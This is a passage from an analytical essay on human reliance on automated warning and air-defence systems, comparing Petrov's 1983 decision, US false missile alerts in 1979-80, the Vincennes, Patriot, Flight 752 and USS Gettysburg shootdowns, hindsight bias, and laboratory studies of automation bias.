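An officer can therefore have good reason for serious alarm at a warning in a tense month, even if the same warning would justify disbelief in a quiet one. September 1983 was tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on the first of the month, killing 269 people, and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. An officer who thought these events had raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 could not have safely dismissed the satellite warning before the radars had time to detect any missiles.

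The benefit of confirmation depends on the sensors failing independently. If one in ten satellite false alarms comes from a fault in shared equipment that also makes the radar display show missiles, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real drops from 98 percent to about 3.5 percent. The Patriot radars that gave matching readings before the F/A-18 shootdown may have failed together in this way.

### American false alerts in 1979 and 1980

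American officers had to judge possible attacks much more often than once a year. After two false alerts in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the conference calls officers held to assess warnings.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
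|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers called the 3,703 routine conferences when sensors picked up a physical event that was not a threat, or when someone repositioned or reconfigured a sensor, so these were not false alarms of an attack. The 147 conferences about possible threats, about one every four days, are a better measure of how often officers had to consider an attack. With that many false alerts and the same invented 1-in-100,000 chance of attack, the chance that any one of them was real would be about 1 in 27,000.

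The four threat assessment conferences each had a different cause. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In November someone accidentally fed simulated attack data into the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that analyzes missile warnings. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one had an unusual range of possible targets. A faulty computer chip caused the last conference, on 3 June.

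Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs that night minute by minute from about 2:25 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. NORAD's officers said they had no sign of a launch, but within about two minutes SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 a separate display at the Pentagon's command center showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

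Everyone concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater, drawing on interviews with Air Force personnel, give three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the information differed between command posts. Officers could check the sensors because satellites and one type of radar fed data directly to all four command posts, while the false numbers came only over the separate line from NORAD. That line constantly carried a test message showing zero missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

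The procedures continued even though the officers did not believe the warning. At 2:49, well after they had rejected the data, the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference, which caused a flying command post in the Pacific to take off. The incident lasted more than half an hour. When the fault returned on 6 June, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although its officers had seen the same error three days earlier.

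Hart and Goldwater thought the people in the system had corrected the machine's mistake, and they called the order to the bomber crews prudent. They accepted the explanation that the duty officer had convened the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and sees no good reason for the conference. He seems to be right about that, but the first order to the bombers is easier to defend. Starting engines takes little effort and can be reversed, so, like a radio call from the USS Stark, it was worth doing even if an attack was very unlikely.

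These officers looked for other evidence and rejected the display, so their beliefs did not show automation bias. They still acted on the display for a while because the rules required it. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack.

### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

Officers who face 147 false threats in 18 months might stop taking threats seriously. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false ones. An extreme example is the operator on the Stark who silenced his missile warning because it sounded too often.

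The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. In one experiment Breznitz describes in *Cry Wolf*, three warnings, A, B and C, preceded the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began. Breznitz measured fear and protective behavior separately, since someone may feel less afraid after a false alarm and still take precautions. Similarly, the bomber crews of June 1980 had to start their engines whatever their commanders believed.

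People usually still answer an unreliable alarm some of the time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who expected half the alarms to be true, for example, would answer about half. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

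Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true can be less accurate than following a fixed rule. Suppose three quarters of alarms are true and nobody can tell which. A person who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while one who answers a random three quarters of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Answering some alarms and not others helps only if the person has other evidence for choosing between them.

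The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as acting when the alarm sounds and reliance as refraining from action while it is silent. For example, an officer complies by starting the engines at every warning and relies on the alarm by reading a novel until the siren sounds. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

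Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In 40 of the 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, a failure they had to respond to by pressing a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

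The group with false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to true ones, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect alarm. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on the equivalent trials, so they were faster than the false-alarm group, even though that group's alarm had caught every failure. The false alarms slowed students down but seldom made them ignore a true alarm. They responded to 93 percent of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, and wrongly accepted 35 percent of the false ones.

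False alarms also reduced reliance. Students who received false alarms steered worse even while the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure and they did not need to check the gauge during silence. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, as Meyer's distinction would predict. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one from the group whose alarm missed failures, so the exact times matter less than the pattern.

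Air traffic controllers did not show the same problem. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data for 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 percent were false, close to the 32 of 72 in the students' false-alarm group. Controllers at centers with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

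The controllers probably did better because they were already watching the aircraft. They could quickly compare an alert with what they knew, whereas the students had to work out the gauge reading from scratch. The comparison is imperfect because controllers are trained professionals and were not randomly assigned to centers. But it suggests that easy access to the underlying data can prevent much of the harm from false alarms. American warning officers had some of that access in 1980, and Petrov had the satellite picture.

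False alarms are much more common in early warning than in these studies. At the air traffic centers, 28 to 58 percent of alerts were false, while every American warning of a possible attack in 1979 and 1980 was false. A West African air traffic system described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) is closer to early warning. Experts judged 313 of its 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. Findings about alarms that are right about half the time may not apply to people who have never seen a true one.

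Designers also have reasons to accept false alarms. In a study of cockpit traffic warnings, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved pilots' accuracy and their performance on a second task. Missing a nuclear attack would be so disastrous that designers are unlikely to choose a warning system that produces more misses than false alarms.

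### Whether the same skepticism would have dismissed a real attack

An officer who called every alarm false without looking at the evidence would have been right in 1983 and in all 147 American cases. These correct dismissals are therefore very weak evidence that the same people would have recognized an attack. The March 1980 case is slightly better evidence, because the missiles were real and American officers took them seriously enough to call in senior commanders.

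Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the system was new, but that was a reason to doubt any alarm, true or false. The small number of missiles was a more useful reason, since it would not have led him to dismiss a report of hundreds. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could probably detect a massive attack, so the kind of attack Petrov expected would probably have looked very different on his screen from the alarm he saw.

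Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss a small but real attack. Suppose only 1 real attack in 100 would appear as a handful of missiles, while half of all false alarms do. Seeing five missiles then makes an attack 50 times less likely, lowering its probability from the original 0.4 percent to about 1 in 14,000. Dismissing the alarm is clearly more likely to be right, but an officer who dismissed every alarm showing only a few missiles would miss every attack of that kind, including an accidental launch or a first few missiles aimed at Moscow. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, and there is no record of past attacks from which to estimate it.

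His expectations also helped him. Podvig writes that Soviet officers believed a nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which made it easier to dismiss alarms in peacetime. The watch on the Stark had made a similar assumption about Iraqi aircraft, but the one they encountered was an exception. In a severe crisis, the same belief would have made a Soviet officer more likely to accept a false alarm.

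American officials worried about this too. After the November 1979 alert, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of "complacency" in handling false alerts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the officers who handled the June errors well could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy who could put nonsense on the displays might gain several minutes while the officers searched for a fault.

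The harm from wrongly dismissing a warning depends on what the country plans to do with it. If Petrov had been wrong, the radars should have picked up the missiles about 15 minutes after launch, and Soviet plans did not require a decision to fire before the first explosions. American bombers had only a few minutes to escape missiles launched from nearby submarines. Starting their engines while officers checked the data protected the crews if a warning was wrongly dismissed, but it caused many needless alerts. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions. This would have prevented both June alerts, but it would also delay the bombers if an attack appeared only in the data from NORAD.

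## Comparing the incidents: rival explanations and the problem of hindsight

Petrov rejected a wrong alarm, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong symbol. One way to compare the incidents is to ask whether the machine was right and whether people acted on what it showed them:

| | People acted on the output | People acted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Patriot units engaging real ballistic missiles in 2003 | USS Vincennes, USS Stark |
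| Machine wrong | The Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns | Petrov in 1983, American officers in June 1980 |

The Vincennes incident fits badly. The ship's main display was correct but hard to read, so the crew seems to have misread it rather than rejected it. The separate IFF readout was misleading.

Nobody on the Stark overruled a machine either. The Phalanx was in standby and the missile alarm was silenced, so the crew had nothing from those systems to follow or reject.

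The officers in June 1980 did not believe their displays but still sent bomber crews to start their engines. The table suits cases in which a machine gives one clear answer and a person accepts or rejects it, as with Petrov's alarm and the Tornado engagement. Few of the other incidents here fit that description.

### Why the table gives no rates

Counting the incidents in each cell would not show whether people trust machines too much or too little, because uneventful decisions, unlike accidents, usually don't lead to inquiries. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, make the same point about policy decisions that turn out well.

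Suppose two air forces each have 20 inquiry reports. In both, ten reports are about crews who followed a wrong machine and ten are about crews who overrode a right one. The reports look the same, but the decisions behind them might be very different:

| | Times crews followed | Disasters | Times crews overrode | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First air force | 10,000 | 10 (1 in 1,000) | 40 | 10 (1 in 4) |
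| Second air force | 100 | 10 (1 in 10) | 1,000 | 10 (1 in 100) |

Nobody could tell from the inquiry reports that overriding the machine was 250 times as dangerous as following it in the first air force, but only a tenth as dangerous in the second.

Correct overrides are especially hard to count. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's secret for years, and the Patriot battery that held its fire on a second F/A-18 is known only through a reporter's anonymous sources. Even the accidents can be counted in different ways. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) puts friendly fire at 25 percent of Patriot's engagements in 2003, while Hawley puts it at 18 percent. Ding's figure is higher because he includes the F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery.

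### Two later shootdowns

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts study the case alongside the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

Iran's civil aviation authority concluded in its final report of March 2021 that the crew had moved the missile unit without realigning its radar to north. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the unit. The operator's message to the command center did not get through, and he fired without permission. In June 2021, a Canadian government team reported finding no evidence of a planned shootdown, but it criticized Iran for not supporting its account with evidence.

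If the Iranian account is right, the operator followed a display that was wrong because of his own unit's mistake. A routine check each time the unit moved would have caught the error without anyone having to doubt the screen during an alert. Iran had also left its airspace open to airliners while its air defenses were expecting an attack.

There is more public evidence about the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes. On 22 December 2024 it fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed just behind the second jet. The ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles at the carrier's group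 that night.

The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding of "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Link 16, a data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew's displays tagged the two jets "unknown."

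TWZ reports that the people on watch did not know that IFF had failed. The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

Investigators nevertheless found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Because a failed IFF system gives no identification rather than a wrong one, this criticism may not mean that the crew followed a machine's error. The press accounts do not report whether a person or a computer first classified the jet as a missile.

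### The crew's expectations or the displays

Fogarty explained the Vincennes incident mainly in psychological terms. His best evidence was that the false altitude reports fit the attack the crew expected. Ding objects that later studies blamed information overload and clumsy displays instead of a shared bias. Dotterway also thought stress mattered less than the Navy had concluded, and put more weight on the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart.

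Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of the system. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he recalled "literally screaming at my boss" about it. He made this argument more than a decade before the shootdown, which makes it good evidence for the display explanation. But he described it after the shootdown, so a memo from the 1970s would be better evidence.

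The reports of a descent do not show which explanation is right, since a mix-up between altitude and distance would also have produced them. Researchers could test the two explanations in a simulator by showing crews the word "ascending" beside the altitude. If crews who expected an attack still reported descents, the old display could not be the whole cause. If the errors disappeared, there would be less reason to think that crews were mentally rejecting the data.

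Lieutenant William Montford, who stood behind Rogers and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, testified that he never saw any sign of a descent. He was in the same dark room during the same battle. His testimony suggests that the mistake was avoidable even with that display, and that expectation affected some people more than others.

Neither explanation fits the Tornado shootdown well. The Patriot crew read its screen correctly, and the symbol on it was wrong.

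### Command decisions before the last five minutes

In a 1993 U.S. Naval Institute article, David Evans asks why Rogers had so little time. Fogarty and the officers who reviewed his work examined the last five minutes at length but paid little attention to the previous half hour, when the Vincennes was heading toward the Iranian gunboats at top speed.

The ship's helicopter had reported that the gunboats fired at it. Its pilot admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of them, although his orders were to stay at least four miles away. Rogers then headed north and asked for permission to fire. The Aegis data showed that the gunboats turned toward his ship only after he received that permission, and by then he was in Iranian waters.

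The time of the turn became public in July 1992, when Admiral Crowe testified to Congress. Newsweek had just published "Sea of Lies," a cover story that accused the Navy of a cover-up. Crowe called the charge "patently false," but he conceded that the tapes showed the Vincennes entering Iranian waters.

Some of the evidence against Rogers comes from people who already knew that the Vincennes had shot down the airliner. In 1989 a former Navy analyst wrote to Carlson, the captain of the Sides, that Rogers had often broken the rules of engagement in training exercises. The analyst claimed to have been horrified by the shootdown "but not surprised." People more easily remember a colleague as reckless after a disaster. The ship's confrontation with an Iranian frigate a month before the shootdown is better evidence, because hindsight could not have influenced headquarters' order for the Vincennes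 to back off.

Evans's account explains why the airliner flew toward a ship in a gun battle, but not why the crew got its altitude wrong. It would be less convincing if captains who had not sought a fight made the same mistake just as often. The Gettysburg is one such case, since it was defending a carrier from missiles and drones when it fired on friendly jets. Other command decisions contributed there, such as keeping the cruiser away from the carrier for weeks. But if "command decisions" includes everything senior officers did beforehand, almost any accident will fit Evans's account.

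### Tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them. He called these "normal accidents" and expected them in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee, and tight coupling leaves too little slack to stop a fault from spreading. Cars driving nose to tail are tightly coupled because when one brakes, the next driver has no time to react.

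According to Ding, Perrow thought better management could not fully solve the problem because tight coupling, which lets small faults spread quickly, calls for central control, while complexity calls for people on the spot who understand the system and can act on their own judgment. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that automation can tighten coupling by speeding up each step.

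The F/A-18 shootdown is probably the best example. Patriot radars placed close together could produce a false missile track when following the same aircraft, and the standby rule then turned an order to prepare into a launch.

Many other failures were familiar and unsurprising. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. The Army also knew before 2003 that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles. The Stark's crew had about an hour and a working radar, so tight coupling does not explain that case either.

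Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because an investigator can find an unexpected interaction after almost any accident. One test would be to loosen the coupling and change nothing else, for instance by adding a delay before automatic fire. If just as many accidents followed, coupling would not be their main cause.

A rival school of researchers studied organizations that run dangerous technology safely, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines. They credit experienced staff, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who defer to whoever knows most. The Gettysburg seems to have lacked some of these. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, weak cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup," meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake firmly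 enough.

### Software decisions made years earlier

Ding thinks both schools start their analysis too late, because many of the decisions that affect safety come before a military receives the software. American military contractors have typically used a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements, design the system, build it and then test it. Operators try it near the end, when basic changes are expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of RCA's requirements for Aegis ended in "one meeting of a few hours."

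Some of the evidence predates the shootdown. Congressional auditors interviewed people about Aegis between September 1987 and March 1988, although they published their report three weeks after the airliner was hit. They found that RCA's test site was on land, could not fire real missiles and used a different version of the system from the one on ships. Ding adds that crews in other tests could guess the rough timing, direction and type of an attack.

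Ding compares one success with three accidents: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The success is the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users, and when demand overloaded the software, they made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a failure would have had different consequences.

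The comparison leaves out the many systems that contractors built by the waterfall process and that had no such accident. If waterfall systems were no more dangerous than ones built with constant feedback from users, Ding's explanation would be hard to defend.

The Gettysburg incident gives some support to the explanation that blames equipment faults. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, TWZ reports. But more than 30 American warships had fought in the same campaign, and the Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet. A shared fault explains why such an accident was possible, but not why it happened on the Gettysburg that night.

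The explanations are therefore less opposed than their supporters suggest. On the Vincennes, design decisions from the 1970s made the altitude easy to misread, Rogers's pursuit of the gunboats left little time to check it, and the crew's expectations may explain why the mistake went uncorrected. For the Tornado, the software and the rules for using it explain most of what happened.

### Judging a decision by how it ended

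Nearly everyone who has explained these incidents already knew how they ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how this can distort judgment. He gave people accounts of events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew, or thought they knew, what had happened rated that outcome as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

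Fischhoff reported that knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003 reprint). He called the tendency to see past events as inevitable "creeping determinism" (quoted in PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2005). FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures (*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*).

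Hindsight can also make people more lenient, by making a disaster seem unavoidable and therefore not the crew's fault. When Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci presented Fogarty's findings in August 1988, he spoke of a "sense of inexorability" about the shootdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Outcome bias is a related error in which people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even if they know exactly what the risks were. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students rated two versions of the case, one in which the man lived and one in which he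 died.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. In half of the versions, the patient made the decision instead of the physician.

| Who rated the decision | Average if the operation succeeded | Average if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 students, physician's decision | 0.85 | −0.05 |
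| 2023 participants, physician's decision | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2023 participants who said outcomes should not count | 1.71 | 0.96 |

The last row covers only 44 people, so its figures are less certain. Across all matched cases in the 1988 experiment, students rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of pairs and the failed version higher in 9 percent. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. These repeated answers may have made the gap smaller than in 2023. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that hindsight bias and outcome bias have independent effects, so correcting one may leave the other in place.

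The participants rated short written cases, whereas a military board has months to review thousands of pages of evidence. Considering the outcome can also be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that if nobody knows what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Their point applies more to the Stark, whose records burned, than to the Vincennes, whose tapes survived.

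The US Navy's verdicts did not depend only on the harm done. Crowe said that Rogers, whose ship killed 290 people, had "acted reasonably." Investigators judged the captain of the Gettysburg much more harshly, although nobody died. The Navy may have been harsher on him because his ship fired on the Navy's own pilots, or more lenient with Rogers because in 1988 it was defending itself against Iran's accusation of a deliberate attack.

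### If the outcomes had been reversed

If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an F-14 on its way to attack, Rogers would have had the same information, mistakes included, and most people would probably have called his decision sound. They might never have learned about the altitude error, because no one would have had much reason to compare the tapes with the crew's memories. Carlson, who had judged the aircraft no threat, would have looked more like Moncrief on the Stark.

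If the attack on the Soviet Union had been real, Petrov's reasoning would have looked like a classic case of bias. An inquiry could have said that he dismissed a warning because it did not match his idea of a war. His reasoning would have been no better or worse, but few people would now call it good judgment.

Investigators could identify some mistakes without knowing the outcome. The Vincennes's tapes showed a climb, so a report of a descent was wrong whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter. They could also establish that a Vincennes operator had left the IFF readout pointing at an airport, and that the Gettysburg's IFF was not working. The decision to fire is different because it also depended on how likely an attack was and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

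Recorded data reduce the problem of hindsight but do not remove it, because the outcome still influences which recordings people examine and which details seem important. The Gettysburg investigators wrote that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). An investigator who already knows the jets were friendly can pick those points out of everything else on the screens, but the crew had to notice them during an attack, with no way of knowing which ones mattered.

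The Navy could test its verdicts by giving experienced officers the recordings without the endings, mixed with recordings of real attacks. If most of them fired on the airliner, it would be hard to call Rogers unusually biased, although they could all be making the same mistake he did.

### Why inquiries tend to blame operators

Ding argues that boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators who do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Fogarty's report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. That count is weak evidence, since any report on a ship's actions would mention its captain often, and Fogarty did recommend changes to the equipment.

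The McCain collision is a better example. Civilian investigators found that the destroyer's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody responsible for the software was held to account.

Similar suspicions arose in 1988. When leaks from Fogarty's investigation blamed the crew, some people in Washington thought the aim was to protect Aegis from criticism, Time reported. Carlson believed investigators were protecting commanders. He told Evans that blaming him for not speaking up would have meant blaming Rogers, and then the admiral who had let Rogers open fire. Carlson had a personal stake, and neither theory has been proved.

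Another, more innocent reason is that recorders capture the last few minutes of an incident, so investigators have the most evidence about the people at the consoles. A design meeting from the 1970s is much harder to reconstruct.

The Gettysburg investigation looked further up the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk to the carrier group, according to Air Force Times. But U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary mentioned training, backup and cohesion and left out the failures of IFF and Link 16, so someone who read only the summary would think the equipment had worked.

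"Automation bias" can shift blame to operators in the same way. Saying that the Gettysburg's crew relied too much on technology suggests a fault in their thinking, but the people on watch did not know that IFF was down, partly because others had not properly reported the failures. Relying on equipment is a bias only if there is reason to doubt it. There was some reason here, since several crew members told investigators that the system had often failed before.

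Kahn and colleagues use the term "automation bias" more broadly, tracing it to confusing interfaces and organizational policies as well as to users. This is fairer to operators but makes the term less useful as an explanation, because it covers a badly designed screen, a bad rule and a careless officer, which need different remedies.

Bode and Watts list three requirements for meaningful human control: operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's decisions. It seems unfair to accuse a crew of automation bias if any of these was missing. Even a crew with all three might have made the same mistake without the machine. Investigators cannot test this by repeating the incident without the machine, but experimenters can compare a group given an automated aid with a group working without one.

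## Laboratory experiments with simulated targeting and air defense

In the usual laboratory test for automation bias, participants watch a display or identify targets with the help of an aid that is nearly always right. The experimenter makes the aid fail on a few chosen trials and compares the results with those of people who did the same trials without an aid. Most military experiments of this kind date from 1990 to 2010. Their aids were simple programs or scripted messages whose error rate the experimenter set, and unlike current AI, they did not learn from data.

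### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the student flight simulation on which much of this work is modeled. Skitka also described it in her report to NASA. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions.

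The 1999 paper's abstract states that the students without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the trials on which the aid failed, but the NASA report's averages show the opposite over the whole session:

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
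| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains of the unaided group's total after subtracting its other scores.)

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer when it failed. If every mistake matters equally, the aid was worth having. But if a mistake made when the aid fails does about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the benefit disappears (11.2 ÷ 6.2 = 1.8). In air defense, following a wrong instruction could mean shooting down an airliner, so a better average score would be a poor reason to adopt such an aid.

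Only one student ignored all six wrong instructions, while 23 percent followed every one. Students who followed more of them tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and that they could leave responsibility for the task to it. Skitka also writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table seem to show the opposite, with fewer errors among students who thought the aid failed often.

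Airline pilots made similar mistakes in another experiment with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, almost all the pilots shut the engine down, Aviation Today reports. Yet the pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that shutting down the engine without other signs would be less safe.

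Mosier and her colleagues, who ran the experiment with pilots, also found that many of the pilots remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. These false memories resemble the Vincennes crew's memories of a descending aircraft, except that a machine's error had created the pilots' expectation. Because such memories can form, investigators cannot safely rely on an operator's statement that they checked the other instruments.

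### Attempts to reduce the errors

Skitka then tested possible remedies on 144 students, who flew the same simulation alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the displays and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some students learned that they could check the instructions, others learned that they must, and a third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

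Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" helped. The most successful training taught students about the two errors, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, or 43 percent. Students told only that they could check followed 3.84, and those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not reliably better.

None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. The on-screen prompt failed to do so because it appeared only beside the aid's messages, and the aid displayed no message when it missed an event. A warning label on a targeting recommendation would have the same weakness.

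### Supplying information or recommending an action

In 1990 William Crocoll and Bruce Coury gave participants a simulated air defense task in which they identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group's aid provided status information about an aircraft's identity, while another group's aid recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were correct, but wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong status information did.

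Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007. Their 18 participants performed a "sensor-to-shooter" task, matching enemy targets that sensors had found with friendly units that could fire on them. An automated aid either organized the information or recommended a match, and it was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Participants decided faster when the aid was right. With the 80 percent aid, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. With the 60 percent aid, both kinds of error hurt performance.

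Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied people redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to new targets. Some used software that narrowed down the missiles they could send to a target (level 3 on Sheridan's scale), while others used software that suggested one missile (level 4). Cummings reported in 2004 that people given a single suggestion made worse decisions when it was wrong. Software that narrows down the options can also leave out the best one, but its user still has to compare those that remain and may notice that something is missing.

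A person who receives a recommendation can act on it without looking at the information behind it. Someone who receives only the information still has to work out what to do, and may catch a mistake in the process. An officer who sees "12,000 feet, climbing, Mode III" might think of an airliner, but one who sees only "engage" has no such clue.

Information can also mislead operators, so these experiments do not support a simple rule that only recommendations are dangerous. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol, which in the four-stage model is information about a track's identity, not a recommended action. The symbol was a conclusion the computer had drawn from the flight path and the missing IFF reply, and it hid that evidence as thoroughly as an order to fire would have. Designers who want to apply Crocoll and Coury's finding would need to show operators the underlying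 evidence too.

### Identifying soldiers as friend or enemy

Ground troops have a version of IFF in which a device on a soldier's weapon queries a possible target and a transponder on a friendly soldier answers. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) examined how far gunners would rely on such equipment. In the experiment, 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some had an aid that was right about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. At all three levels, students accepted wrong advice more often than they rejected right advice.

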